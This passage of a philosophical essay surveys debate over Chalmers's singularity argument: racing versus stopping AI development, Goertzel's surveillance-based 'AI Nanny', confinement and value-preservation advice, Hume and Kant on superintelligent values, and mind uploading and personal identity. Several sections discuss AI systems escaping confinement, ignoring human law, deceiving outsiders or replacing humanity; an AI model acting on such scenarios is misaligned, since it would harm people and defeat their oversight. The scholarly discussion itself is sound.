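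The West Point argument depends on who does the harm. Suppose that two countries could build AI+. If both race, one of them certainly builds it, and our country gets there first with probability $q$. If our country stops, the other builds it anyway with probability $r$. Let $k$ be the harm our country expects from its own AI+, as a fraction of the harm it expects from the rival's. Counting only harms, racing costs $qk+(1-q)$ and stopping costs $r$, so stopping is better when

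$$r<1-q(1-k).$$

If the two countries are equally likely to win the race ($q=0.5$), the condition works out as follows.

| Harm from our own AI+, compared with the rival's | Stopping is better if the chance that the rival builds it anyway is below |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One-fifth as much | 60% |
| Half as much | 75% |
| The same | 100% |

The consensus at West Point corresponds to the top rows, with a rival who is almost certain to carry on. The bottom row covers the case where the main danger is that nobody can control the machine. It then makes little difference who builds it, so stopping is better if there is any chance that the rival would stop too. (The calculation leaves out the benefits of having AI+, which favour racing, and treaties, which might lower $r$.) The argument for a race is therefore much weaker for a government that fears the machine more than it fears the other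 country.

Chalmers allows centuries for AI++ to arrive, so a short pause in AI development doesn't affect his conclusion. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A six-month pause would not have been a defeater, even with full compliance. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly, which is closer to what Chalmers means by active prevention. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A worldwide ban on those terms would be a defeater until both conditions were met.

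When one company pauses its own training while others continue, only one builder stops. Its decision is still some evidence for Chalmers's view of motives, because it shows that developers can choose to pause despite strong commercial reasons to continue. Rules that require audits or internal controls but allow the work to continue would at most slow an explosion, unless complying became too expensive.

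### Prinz on simulation and doom

Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that Chalmers's argument proves both too much and too little. It proves too much because, if the reasoning were right, the singularity would already exist. In that case, he thought, we are doomed. As Chalmers reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. If a singularity is likely, one has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings exist.
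2. Such beings create many simulated worlds, so there are many more simulated people than unsimulated ones.
3. We are therefore probably simulated.
4. Our creators will probably destroy us before we reach AI++ and become a threat to them.
5. So one of Chalmers's defeaters, a catastrophe, is predictable.

The second and third steps come from Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. If there are a thousand simulated people for every unsimulated one, and nobody can tell which they are, then each person's chance of being simulated is 1,000 in 1,001. But Bostrom's argument also leaves open that civilisations usually die out before they can run such simulations, or that they choose not to. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom puts the probability that we are simulated at around 20%. On that figure, Prinz's defeater has at most about a 20% chance of operating, even if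 every creator destroys every simulated world that comes close to AI++.

Chalmers disputed the fourth step. He had some sympathy for Bostrom's argument, but he thought that nobody would be watching most simulations. Superintelligent beings would run millions of them at once, leave them unattended, and collect the statistics at the end. Unwatched worlds would pose little danger to their creators, so the creators would have no need to destroy them. Chalmers had already suggested in a footnote to his original paper that, if we are simulated, we are probably in one of billions of simulations running unattended.

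This is a good answer to the claim that our creators will kill us, but an unattended simulation could still prevent AI++ even if its creators weren't hostile. A simulated world can't contain more memory than the computer that runs it. If the creators set aside a fixed amount for each run, machines inside might reach that limit and stop improving. A limit on speed would matter less, because the inhabitants would slow down along with their world and wouldn't notice. Chalmers would call a memory limit a situational defeater, because it is a shortage of resources.

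Prinz also thought that people might destroy themselves before any singularity in more ordinary ways, through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers neither accepted nor rejected this. He said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity if no defeater occurs. That reply is consistent, but it leaves open how likely such disasters are.

### Shanahan's contented machines

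Murray Shanahan thinks the wish to create successors might disappear as minds improve. In *Satori Before Singularity*, he argues that the human mind has a built-in habit of dividing the world into a private inner self and everything outside it. Because people can distinguish how things seem from how they are, they can wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything they perceive is an illusion. That raises questions about the self and consciousness that no experiment seems able to settle. Shanahan calls this the reflective condition. A post-reflective mind has confronted these questions for so long and so intensely that they no longer trouble it. He finds descriptions of something like this in Wittgenstein's later philosophy and in Buddhist writings.

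Shanahan thinks few people, if any, really achieve this, because evolution built the human mind to protect an individual organism. An AI would not have that heritage. To show what it might be like, he adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell about creatures that frequently split in two and merge, passing on their memories each time. Shanahan spaces out the splits and mergers so that the creatures can complete a train of thought. They could still do science and wonder whether they were being deceived. But where Descartes concluded "I think, I am", they would more naturally conclude only that there is thought. Software could split and merge more easily than animals, since a computer can copy and combine memories.

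Shanahan sees no reason to expect a post-reflective mind to want to reproduce or modify itself. If every AI+ were post-reflective and made no successors, satori (the Zen Buddhist term for enlightenment) would be one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters, and the explosion would stop at AI+.

Shanahan says he isn't predicting this, and that machines might reach AI++ before becoming post-reflective. A mind with no wish to create successors might also help to design one if somebody asked, and Shanahan assumes at the outset that people might use AI to create better AI. He also defines AI+ more narrowly than Chalmers does, excluding systems that are only faster, larger or more numerous than human-level AI. He allows that any number of powerful, destructive machines might remain reflective or pre-reflective forever. Some of those could be AI+ in Chalmers's sense, and enlightenment would not restrain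 them.

If such minds have philosophical insights that nobody has anticipated, as Chalmers expected, it is hard to be confident about whether they will lose interest in creating successors.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel proposed that people build a motivational defeater on purpose. His "AI Nanny" would be a machine about as far above humans as humans are above apes, which puts it between AI+ and AI++. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large number of robots, and its job would be to prevent dangerous technologies while people worked out how to have a good singularity. Its built-in goals would include:

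- not changing those goals, and not increasing its own intelligence quickly;
- helping to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- doing nothing that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance;
- listening to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its instructions;
- handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technological progress, and that as it continues, small groups can do more damage with fewer resources while people become less able to monitor them. He also thinks that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable, and that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to produce a good singularity. He admits that part of him rebels against the idea of a Nanny, but he compares it with government, which he also considers unpleasant but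 necessary.

Goertzel's commentary, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), presented the Nanny as a plausible way for Chalmers's motivational defeaters to arise, and allowed that it might prevent the singularity forever. The 200-year version would only delay it. Since the Nanny must eventually hand over to something more intelligent, AI++ could still arrive "within centuries", as Chalmers's conclusion requires. But the delay would conflict with his third premise, because AI++ would not follow AI+ within decades.

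Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration, but he saw a timing problem. Building a Nanny must be harder than building an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, because it needs everything the ordinary AI has plus its special goals. So by the time people finish a Nanny at level $n$, somebody will probably have an ordinary AI at level $n+1$, making the Nanny obsolete. An enormous worldwide project might get ahead of everyone else, but Chalmers wasn't sure such coordination was feasible. A single breakaway project could make the outcome worse than if nobody had attempted a Nanny.

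Goertzel had considered a similar objection, that someone might create a technology more intelligent than the Nanny. He answered that the Nanny would be far more intelligent than the people it was watching, like a clever person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. This answer works if the Nanny is already in charge when the rival project begins. In the case Chalmers describes, the rival is finished first, and the Nanny can't easily catch up because its goals forbid it to improve quickly.

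The proposal is meant to make up for a lack of cooperation, but it also seems to require that cooperation. Goertzel concedes that either one party would have to impose the Nanny on everybody else or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today. Governments that could agree to give one machine control of the world's surveillance and robots could probably also agree to limit AI research. Goertzel's best reply would be that such a limit is easier to agree on than to enforce, and that the Nanny would enforce it.

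Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a different objection, summarised in LessWrong's *Nanny AI*: programming a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of programming a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence with reliably benign goals. Goertzel thinks a Nanny avoids the hardest of these, keeping the same goals through radical self-improvement. It does avoid that one, at least for 200 years, but its designers would still have to state goals for a machine more powerful than any government. Goertzel admits that this is a tough problem with no perfect solution.

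### Chalmers's advice

Chalmers doesn't try to settle whether an explosion would be good or bad, and he distinguishes what would be good for us from what would be good from a neutral point of view. The two can conflict. If machines replaced humanity altogether, that would plausibly be bad for us, but someone who thinks that the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity could consider it an improvement. For the near term, he asks how people should design AI to get the best expected outcome, and his main recommendations are:

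1. Build human-based AI first, if possible.
2. If not, give AI human-friendly values.
3. Make the first systems want not to create successors.
4. Go slowly.

Human-based AI, meaning an enhanced human or an emulated brain, would probably have the same basic values as the person it came from. Human values are imperfect, but people understand the imperfections. Chalmers doubted that anyone could deter other kinds of AI research, and his cautious schedule for emulation ended around 2300, so there is little hope that it will come first. The large language models of the 2020s fit neither of his categories neatly. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing but don't copy any person's brain, so his reason for expecting an emulation to share our values doesn't apply to them.

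For AI that isn't human-based, Chalmers suggests two ways of making its values friendly. Designers could make it want to satisfy people's desires, but it might do so by changing those desires. Or they could make it value the things people value, such as peace or scientific progress, but it might then compete with people for them. Neutral values can be dangerous too. Chalmers says that if an AI+ valued scientific progress and had no view about human existence, we couldn't expect humans to survive in the long run.

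The values also have to last through every generation. Chalmers gives the example of a crisis in which an AI can save the world only by immediately creating a powerful successor, with no time to get its values right. Even a small risk per generation adds up. Suppose that each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its values intact. The chance that they survive is 93% after seven generations and 61% after 49, the number needed to reach 100 times the starting level at 10% a time. If gains shrink slightly, so that the same rise takes 168 generations, the chance falls to 18%. An explosion that takes many small steps therefore needs more reliable inheritance at each step than one that takes a few large ones.

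His third recommendation would limit the number of steps that people have to take on trust. Designers would give the first AI and AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems, which would act as a motivational defeater. They would study these systems before deciding whether to build the next generation, which would start with the same aversion. Chalmers calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and says it is very far from foolproof. He also thought that AI without goals of its own might be a useful first step, but that other kinds would soon follow.

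Yudkowsky and others want a proof that an AI and all its descendants would always have benign values. Chalmers regards this as an ideal to aim for, but thinks it optimistic to expect the first AI to be developed that way. He also recommends confining AI as an early precaution, though not as a lasting solution. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy would never release a confined system, even if it seemed benign, but Chalmers thinks somebody will eventually produce an unconfined AI+ and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

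Every item on the list takes time or limits capability, so competition discourages all of them. Chalmers says that financial, intellectual and military rivalry may lead developers to ignore such constraints, and he largely sets aside the question of how to impose them. The reasoning he heard at West Point applies to slowing down as much as to stopping. His advice is therefore most useful to a developer with a comfortable lead, or to several developers who can agree to follow it.

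### Hume, Kant and the values of a superintelligence

Most of this advice assumes that an AI will keep the values its designers give it, however intelligent it becomes. This fits David Hume's view that reason doesn't determine what anyone should want, so a perfectly rational being could have any goals. Bostrom later called a version of this claim the orthogonality thesis, the name most people in AI safety now use. Immanuel Kant disagreed. He thought that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral.

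If Hume is right, greater intelligence offers no protection against bad values. A superintelligence that wanted something terrible would be very good at getting it. But designers would have some control, because becoming better at reasoning would not give a later system a reason to abandon its values.

If Kant is right and more intelligent systems are also more rational, a sufficiently intelligent AI might reject its predecessors' values as irrational. Later generations of AI would be harder to constrain, but they might have better values than the ones people tried to give them. Chalmers says that an intelligence explosion could then bring a "morality explosion", and that we could presumably expect the resulting systems to be benign.

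That last step is too quick, because Chalmers has already allowed that replacing humanity might be good from a neutral point of view, though bad for us. A perfectly moral superintelligence that reached this conclusion might replace us. He does point out several other weaknesses in the hopeful version. Intelligence may not bring rationality with it, and rationality in Kant's sense may already include morality, so a machine could be extremely intelligent without being rational in that sense.

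Awret finds Kantian elements in Schmidhuber and Tipler. Schmidhuber's Gödel machines can rewrite their own values, and Awret considers this Kantian even if the machines decide to rid the planet of living things. But a Gödel machine changes itself only when it can prove that the change serves the goals it already has. That is closer to Hume, since reason works out how to achieve the goals and doesn't judge them. Tipler holds that an intelligence explosion must be based on honest agents, because an AI+ has to be honest to produce good science. An AI+ may need to be honest about its data and with its colleagues, but it could still deceive outsiders, and an honest machine might still be unkind.

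Chalmers leaned toward Hume's view, though he was not certain. He warned that discussions of AI tend to assume a Humean design, with the goals in one part of the system and the reasoning in another. Such designs are possible, but it isn't obvious that all AI systems will have one, or that human minds work this way.

Given this uncertainty, there is a practical case for acting as though Hume were right. If he is, choosing a machine's values carefully is essential. If Kant is right, the effort may be wasted, but a machine that can reject bad values can presumably also improve on well-meant ones. Relying on Kant and being wrong would be much worse. Choosing values could still do harm if the designers managed to make them impossible to revise, because that would lock in their mistakes.

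### Whose values, and whose laws?

The writer Pamela McCorduck doubted that there is any single set of human values to give a machine. According to Awret, she thought human values were too varied for simple proposals about constraining an AI from the inside. She also thought that structural defeaters were more likely than motivational ones. In Chalmers's terms, structural obstacles are not defeaters, because they mean that the capacity for an explosion is missing.

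Several of Chalmers's own examples support McCorduck's point about values. He expects people to disagree about whether immortality would be good and whether losing existing traditions quickly would be bad. Even people who share a value such as justice disagree about what it requires. An AI that wanted to fulfil human wishes or obey human commands would therefore face conflicting ones. The objection is weaker against very modest aims. Hardly anyone wants humanity exterminated, and an AI that shared only that aversion would avoid the worst outcome. So her point counts mainly against the hope that friendly values would settle everything else.

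Robin Hanson thought that people should worry less about values and more about law. In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), he says the conflicts Chalmers describes between more and less capable beings are the familiar conflicts between generations. Older people have always had to live alongside younger ones who would eventually be stronger and might not share their loyalties. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a blog post about his commentary, Hanson recommends strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. The older generation could save directly for its later years and pay the younger one to preserve old loyalties. Awret adds that in this scenario an AI++ would have a legal duty to upload us.

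Chalmers replied that the gap in power between AI+ and humans is far greater than the gap between young and old. AI+ systems may gain more by taking another path than people can offer them, and they may have little reason to respect human law. He pointed out that legal stability may count for little even when both sides share human values, as in meetings between indigenous and invading societies. Whether contracts would work therefore depends on the AI systems' values, which is the problem Hanson hoped to avoid.

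Hanson's strongest answer is his suggestion that the same institutions should keep peace among people, among machines, and between the two. If AI systems need courts and property rights to deal with one another, they might hesitate to rob their human creditors, because each would fear being robbed next. This requires many systems of roughly equal power, so it fails if one becomes much stronger than the rest. It also fails if the machines can draw a clear line between themselves and us. Chalmers raised this worry in 2010, when he wrote that a powerful AI's laws might protect us no better than our laws protect ants.

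## Uploading, consciousness and personal identity

People who can't count on friendly values or on law might keep a place in the world by becoming superintelligent. Chalmers sees four possibilities for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people and machines have little or no contact, which he thinks would cut people off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority might be bearable if the machines valued human happiness above everything, but he thinks it would greatly diminish the significance of people's lives. It also may not be workable when the machines think so much faster. He prefers integration, in which people become the machines' peers.

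Chalmers expects enhanced people to give up their biological core eventually, so integration probably requires them to move their mental processes to a computer. His paper therefore ends with two old philosophical problems, whether the system in the computer would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

Chalmers describes three forms of uploading. In the destructive form, technicians freeze a brain, slice it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a simulation. In the gradual form, tiny robots each attach to a neuron, learn to imitate it and replace it, then move on to others until no original neurons remain. The nondestructive form would need a scanner fine enough to record a living brain without harming it, and he sees no prospect of such technology soon.

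### Would an upload be conscious?

Biological theorists hold that only living things can be conscious, while functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a computer with the right organisation could be conscious. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either, and he sees no difference in principle that would favour neurons.

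His argument concerns a *functional isomorph* of a brain, which has an element for every neuron that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. He assumes that such a system is possible. Suppose that surgeons replace Dave's neurons with these elements, a few at a time. Each new part affects its neighbours just as the old one did, so Dave behaves exactly as he would have without the surgery, and he goes on saying that he is conscious. Three things could happen to his experience:

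1. It vanishes suddenly, when the surgeons replace one particular part.
2. It fades over many replacements.
3. It stays throughout.

To test the first possibility, Chalmers imagines dividing the crucial part into ten smaller ones and replacing them one at a time. Dave's experience then either fades over the ten steps, which is the second possibility, or vanishes at one of them. If it vanishes, the surgeons can divide the part replaced at that step in the same way. Eventually either the experience fades, or a full conscious life ends with the replacement of a single neuron or something even smaller. Chalmers finds the latter extremely unlikely.

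If Dave's experience fades, there is a stage at which he has lost some of it. He might hear but no longer see, or see only in black and white. Yet he still describes the red of a tomato, and plausibly still believes that he sees it. Dave would be conscious but badly wrong about his own consciousness. Some people with brain damage are blind and insist that they can see, but they bump into the furniture, whereas Dave makes no such mistakes. Chalmers concludes that experience most plausibly remains throughout, and that a full upload would therefore be conscious.

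A biological theorist can reply that the surgeons chose parts that would keep Dave's reports the same, so he would give those reports whether or not his experience was fading. If experience did depend on living cells, we should expect the mismatch between reports and experience that Chalmers finds so implausible. Chalmers also predicts that once people have partly uploaded friends and relatives who behave normally, doubting their consciousness will seem like doubting that people of another ethnicity are conscious. He may be right about what people will believe, but that isn't evidence that the belief will be true. People of different ethnicities have the same kind of brain, which partial uploads don't share. Chalmers's argument shows that the biological view has a strange consequence, which is a good reason to doubt the view but doesn't refute it.

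Chalmers adds a second argument, which he calls "dancing qualia", to show that an isomorph's experiences would also be the same in kind as the original's. In this thought experiment, a silicon circuit would make Dave see blue where his own neurons make him see red. Surgeons install the circuit beside the neurons, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch back and forth would change the colours he sees, but he would never notice, because the two circuits work identically. Chalmers finds this implausible and infers that consciousness depends only on a system's pattern of causal organisation. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, because wetness depends on what something is made of, but he thinks a simulated conscious system would be conscious, just as a simulated computer is a computer.

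These arguments apply only to systems that copy the brain closely. A coarser emulation could still satisfy the first premise of the singularity argument without giving anyone reason to think it is conscious.

### A dualist who expects conscious machines

Chalmers's confidence that machines could be conscious surprised some readers because he is a property dualist, who believes that consciousness involves fundamental properties over and above the physical ones. He explains that the two views answer different questions. He thinks that a physical system's organisation determines whether it is conscious, and that consciousness itself is not physical. A dualist has no special reason to think that only carbon-based systems can be conscious.

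Daniel Dennett thought that this combination was the real subject of the paper. *Chalmers' Singularity*, a blog post announcing the journal issue, reprints the opening of Dennett's commentary. There he praises the paper as clear and fair, then calls it a "mystery story of sorts" whose solution, if it is one, appears only at the end. Chalmers thought this was a misreading, since his views about consciousness are marginal to the paper.

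By Chalmers's account, Dennett liked the fading and dancing arguments and asked why they hadn't led Chalmers to *type-A materialism*, the view that someone who knew all the physical facts would know everything about experience. Chalmers rejects this view, using Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour but not what it is like to see red. Philosophers call this limit on what one can work out from physical knowledge an epistemic gap.

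Chalmers gives two answers. First, fading and dancing experiences are strange but not logically impossible. Second, even if they were impossible, the arguments would show only that a brain and its silicon isomorph are on a par, so that if one is conscious the other is too. The epistemic gap between silicon and experience would be the same as the gap between neurons and experience, or absent if neurons have none, a point he sums up as "epistemic gap in, epistemic gap out".

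This seems right, because the arguments compare two physical systems and so can't settle how either is related to experience. But Chalmers's position does need a fundamental law of nature linking organisation to experience, and Dennett would presumably count that against it. Dennett also offered seven explanations of why Chalmers resists materialism, among them faith, fame and Freud. Chalmers replied that many people share his reasons, including Ray Kurzweil, who is clearly not hostile to machines.

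Kurzweil's commentary defended much the same combination. Chalmers reports him as thinking that attributing consciousness to anybody else takes a leap of faith, and that machines that appear conscious almost certainly will be. Chalmers was highly sympathetic, but Kurzweil's claim about machines goes further than the replacement argument supports. The argument gives no reason to think that a machine is conscious if it talks convincingly about its feelings but is organised nothing like a brain.

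The philosopher Richard Brown used simulated worlds to challenge the argument from zombies, which are imaginary beings physically identical to people but without any experience. Dualists argue that if zombies are possible, consciousness can't be physical. Brown tried to show that a materialist could accept zombies. Suppose consciousness is a biological process, so a simulated person isn't conscious. If the simulated world copies our physics perfectly, he argued, the simulated person is a physical duplicate of a real one, and so a zombie.

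Chalmers rejects the last step because a simulated brain consists of silicon, not neurons, so it duplicates how a brain functions but not what it physically is. It would seem to the other inhabitants of the simulation to be made of neurons, just as a liquid on another planet could seem like water without being water. A biological materialist can accept functional duplicates that lack consciousness without giving up materialism.

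### Would the upload be Dave?

A conscious upload might not be the same person as the original. Chalmers points out that a twin identical to you molecule for molecule would have the same organisation and the same kind of experiences as you. But if someone killed you and spared the twin, you would be dead. So uploading could preserve a person's organisation without preserving the person. Chalmers calls the view that the original person survives uploading optimistic and the view that they don't pessimistic, and gives an argument for each.

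The pessimist's argument starts from nondestructive uploading. Yesterday a scanner copied Dave's brain into a computer and left the original unharmed. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave will naturally think that he is Dave and has a right to Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is some sort of copy. Then:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.
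2. If that is so, DigiDave is not identical to Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.

The second premise is plausible because DigiDave is the same in both cases, which differ only in what happened to a brain somewhere else. An optimist could accept a closest-continuer theory, on which Dave survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. That would be BioDave if he exists and DigiDave if he doesn't. On this theory, destroying BioDave makes Dave survive as DigiDave, and many people would object that whether a person survives shouldn't depend on what happens to somebody else.

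An optimist could instead say that DigiDave is Dave in both cases. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, so both would be Dave and therefore identical to each other. They can't be identical, since one may be asleep while the other is awake.

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the case as fission, an idea he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In one example of fission, surgeons separate the two halves of a brain and put each in its own body, where it works well. Neither resulting person is identical to the original, but each stands in the relation to the original that matters in ordinary survival. In this sense, Dave could survive as both BioDave and DigiDave. An awkward consequence is that BioDave may have no better right to Dave's house than DigiDave.

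### One per cent a month

The optimist's argument starts from gradual uploading. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that works in the same way. Let $\text{Dave}_n$ be the result after $n$ months, with $\text{Dave}_0$ the original. Then:

1. For every $n<100$, $\text{Dave}_{n+1}$ is identical to $\text{Dave}_n$.
2. If so, $\text{Dave}_{100}$ is identical to Dave.
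3. So $\text{Dave}_{100}$ is identical to Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, since if $a=b$ and $b=c$, then $a=c$. Someone who denies the first premise has to say which 1% made the difference, and Chalmers can then replace that part neuron by neuron, as he did in his argument about consciousness. They would end up having to accept that losing one neuron would kill a person, and that the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing people without their knowledge.

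A critic will notice that this resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, yet eventually no heap is left. Perhaps survival also comes in degrees, and the surgeons kill Dave little by little. Chalmers replies that it isn't clear why we should prefer this view to the view that Dave exists throughout, and that if we do accept it, the slow replacement of matter in every living brain may be killing us too. He also argues more directly for optimism. If Dave stays awake, replacing a few neurons at a time never interrupts his stream of consciousness, so one stream runs through the whole process, and a person whose stream continues has survived.

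Chalmers then imagines speeding up gradual uploading from years to hours, then to minutes, and finally to an instant. This gives the optimist a second argument, that if Dave survives gradual uploading, he also survives instant uploading, because it is hard to see how speed alone could matter. In Chalmers's view, the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate systems matter because they pass Dave's identity from one system to the next. Similarly, the ship of Theseus remains the same ship when its planks are replaced one by one, but a copy built from scratch is a new ship.

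The table gives a sense of how this reply might work. It assumes a brain of $10^{11}$ neurons, replaced at an even rate.

| Time for the whole brain | Neurons replaced every tenth of a second | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 months | 38 | 0.00000004% |
| 10 hours | 280,000 | 0.0003% |
| 1 minute | 170 million | 0.17% |
| 1 second | 10 billion | 10% |
| A tenth of a second | 100 billion | 100% |

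In the first three rows, nearly all of the old system is still working whenever a new part joins it. In the fourth, a tenth of the brain changes in about the time it takes to notice a sound, and in the last there may be no working intermediate system. A pessimist can therefore say that speed matters because it removes the intermediate stages, but must then accept either that there is a sharp cutoff for survival somewhere between a minute and an instant, or that survival comes in degrees, which seemed so odd in the gradual case.

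The same argument from small steps also works in reverse. Someone certain that instant uploading is death could imagine slowing it down a little at a time and conclude that gradual uploading is death as well. The steps show only that both methods have the same outcome, unless some point between them separates survival from death. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, conclude that nobody should prefer one method to the other as a way of preserving identity. The philosopher Clas Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* answers their objection and argues that one can rationally believe that people survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying.

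### What philosophers believe

Philosophers' views were almost as evenly balanced as the two arguments. Chalmers reports the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which asked 931 professional philosophers about personal identity and about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. The table shows how the supporters of each theory answered.

| Theory of personal identity | Share holding it | Teletransportation is survival | It is death |
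|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological (memories and other mental connections) | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological (the same brain or organism) | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact (something beyond both) | 12% | 33% | 47% |
| All respondents | | 38% | 31% |

A later comparison of the surveys puts the 2009 figure for survival at 36%. These numbers include philosophers who only leaned towards an answer. The rest were undecided, were unfamiliar with the question or held some other view.

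The second survey, in 2020, asked directly about uploading, which it described as replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival and 54.2% towards death. More philosophers answered the question about teletransportation, with 35% favouring survival and 40% death. The 2020 survey covered a much wider group of departments, so its totals aren't directly comparable with those of 2009. Among comparable departments, support for survival in teletransportation stayed at 36%, while support for death rose from 31% to 34%.

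Unlike uploading, teletransportation builds a new living brain, so some of the extra pessimism about uploading probably comes from doubts that a computer could be conscious, which Chalmers expected biological theorists to have. The question also didn't specify whether the replacement was gradual or instant, which people who followed his reasoning would want to know before answering.

### Gaps in space

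The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubted that anyone could survive uploading. As Chalmers reports their first argument, destructive uploading could put a person in Australia at one moment and in the United States at the next, without the person passing through anywhere in between. They argued that objects don't move this way, at least if objects are substances.

Chalmers answered that some objects do move from one place to another without crossing the space between. Yale University moved from Wethersfield to New Haven, and it is easy to imagine that it did so instantly, by decree. A database can also move from one computer to another by copying and deletion. These examples refute a rule about all objects, but they may not help much with people. Chalmers himself said, when discussing the ship of Theseus, that questions about ships seem to be partly verbal, while the survival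 of a person is a deeper matter. A university is surely more like a ship than a person. Chalmers argued that Corabi and Schneider can't use this difference, because they meant their argument to work even if people are ordinary material things and nothing more fundamental.

They also thought gradual uploading has the same gap, at the "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the new system comes into being. Chalmers said his process has no such moment. A working system exists the whole time, first fully biological, then 99% biological and 1% silicon, and so on until it is all silicon. If Dave changes location, he does so one neuron at a time.

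Their last objection was duplication. If gradual uploading preserves the continuity of consciousness, they argued, technicians could gradually upload one person to two places, and the same stream of consciousness would continue in both. Chalmers doubts that this would be so easy, because the uploaded parts have to work with the rest of the living brain throughout. A second set of parts that had no effect on the brain would be only a backup, and if both sets controlled it together, they would be parts of a single system. He allows that two separate systems might be made to emerge in the end, but says this would be another case of fission, which is a puzzle for any theory of survival, not only for uploading.

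Chalmers's answers are convincing about the process he describes, but Corabi and Schneider maintained in a later response that gradual uploading raises the same problems as instant uploading.

### Continuity and the self

The philosopher Barry Dainton accepted that a person survives gradual uploading but not destructive uploading, because he held that survival consists in the continuity of consciousness. Dreamless sleep is a difficulty for this view because it interrupts consciousness. According to Chalmers, Dainton's answer is that the same person went to bed and woke up if the evening's and morning's experiences would have belonged to a single stream of consciousness had the sleeper stayed conscious. After destructive uploading there is no such potential for a continuous stream.

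Dainton also found a tension in Chalmers's position. Chalmers had some sympathy both for the theory that identity is a deep further fact and for the theory that there are no deep facts about it, but if continuity of consciousness is enough for identity, that seems to rule out both. Chalmers replied that he had called continuity the best *guide* to identity, and that a guide can mislead. He finds it at least conceivable that one self could replace another in the middle of a stream of consciousness without anyone noticing. Sleep raises a similar doubt, because even if a stream that ran all night would have had a single subject, interrupting it might have produced two.

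Chalmers calls the deep kind of survival "Edenic", meaning survival as our intuitions naively present it, and he is a little sceptical that it exists. If it doesn't, none of the many relations between a person today and a person tomorrow, including memory, causation and continuity of consciousness, has absolute weight. In that case, he leans towards the extreme conclusion that the special concern people feel for their own future is irrational, or at best has no rational basis.

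The psychologist Susan Blackmore defended this view in her commentary, *She Won't Be Me*. She allowed that there are other reasons to care about future selves, such as wanting someone to finish your projects or thinking that everybody does better if people look after their future selves. Chalmers said that he finds the special concern impossible to abandon, whatever the arguments. He added that if people come to care about their uploaded selves much as they care about their biological ones, uploading will be on a par with ordinary survival.

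That conclusion makes uploading much less frightening, but it also removes the hope that made integration attractive. On Blackmore's view, a person who uploads loses nothing they would have kept by not uploading, and gains no more than they would by leaving a worthy successor.

### Why gradual uploading is safest

Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo it. He is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and confident that it is the safest form of uploading. One can support the second claim by comparing the methods under each theory of identity, without settling which theory is true.

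| If survival requires | Gradual uploading | Instant destructive uploading |
|---|---|---|
| The original brain or organism | Death | Death |
| An unbroken stream of consciousness | Survival | Death |
| Psychological continuity | Survival | Survival |
| Being the closest continuer | Survival | Survival |

Under each of these theories, if Dave survives the instant method, he also survives the gradual one. Someone who gives any weight to the second row should therefore prefer the gradual method, other things being equal. If Wiley and Koene are right, the gradual method has no advantage, but choosing it does no harm unless the slower procedure is riskier in practice.

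The table doesn't show that anyone should upload. Somebody who accepts the first row should keep their brain, and many of the philosophers in the 2020 survey would agree. Nondestructive uploading carries no risk for the original person. But the original, BioDave, is still slow and mortal, so on the pessimist's view he has gained only a digital twin.

Integration also requires engineers to enhance the uploaded Dave, not just copy him, perhaps until he has a wholly different kind of mind. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to hold that a person survives this if it happens one component at a time, with psychological continuity at every stage. But he defines AI++ as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and this comparison gives a reason for doubt. If scientists slowly enhanced a mouse until it could read philosophy, it isn't obvious that the original mouse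 would still exist.

### Preserved brains and reconstruction

Gradual uploading may not arrive in time for anyone now alive. People can already arrange to have their brains frozen at death, and Chalmers notes that their views on identity affect the instructions they should leave. Reviving the brain itself would be like waking someone from a long coma. Scanning it into a computer without reviving it raises the same questions as destructive uploading, so someone pessimistic about surviving uploading should ask to wait until the brain can be revived. Nobody knew whether freezing preserves enough information for revival or scanning.

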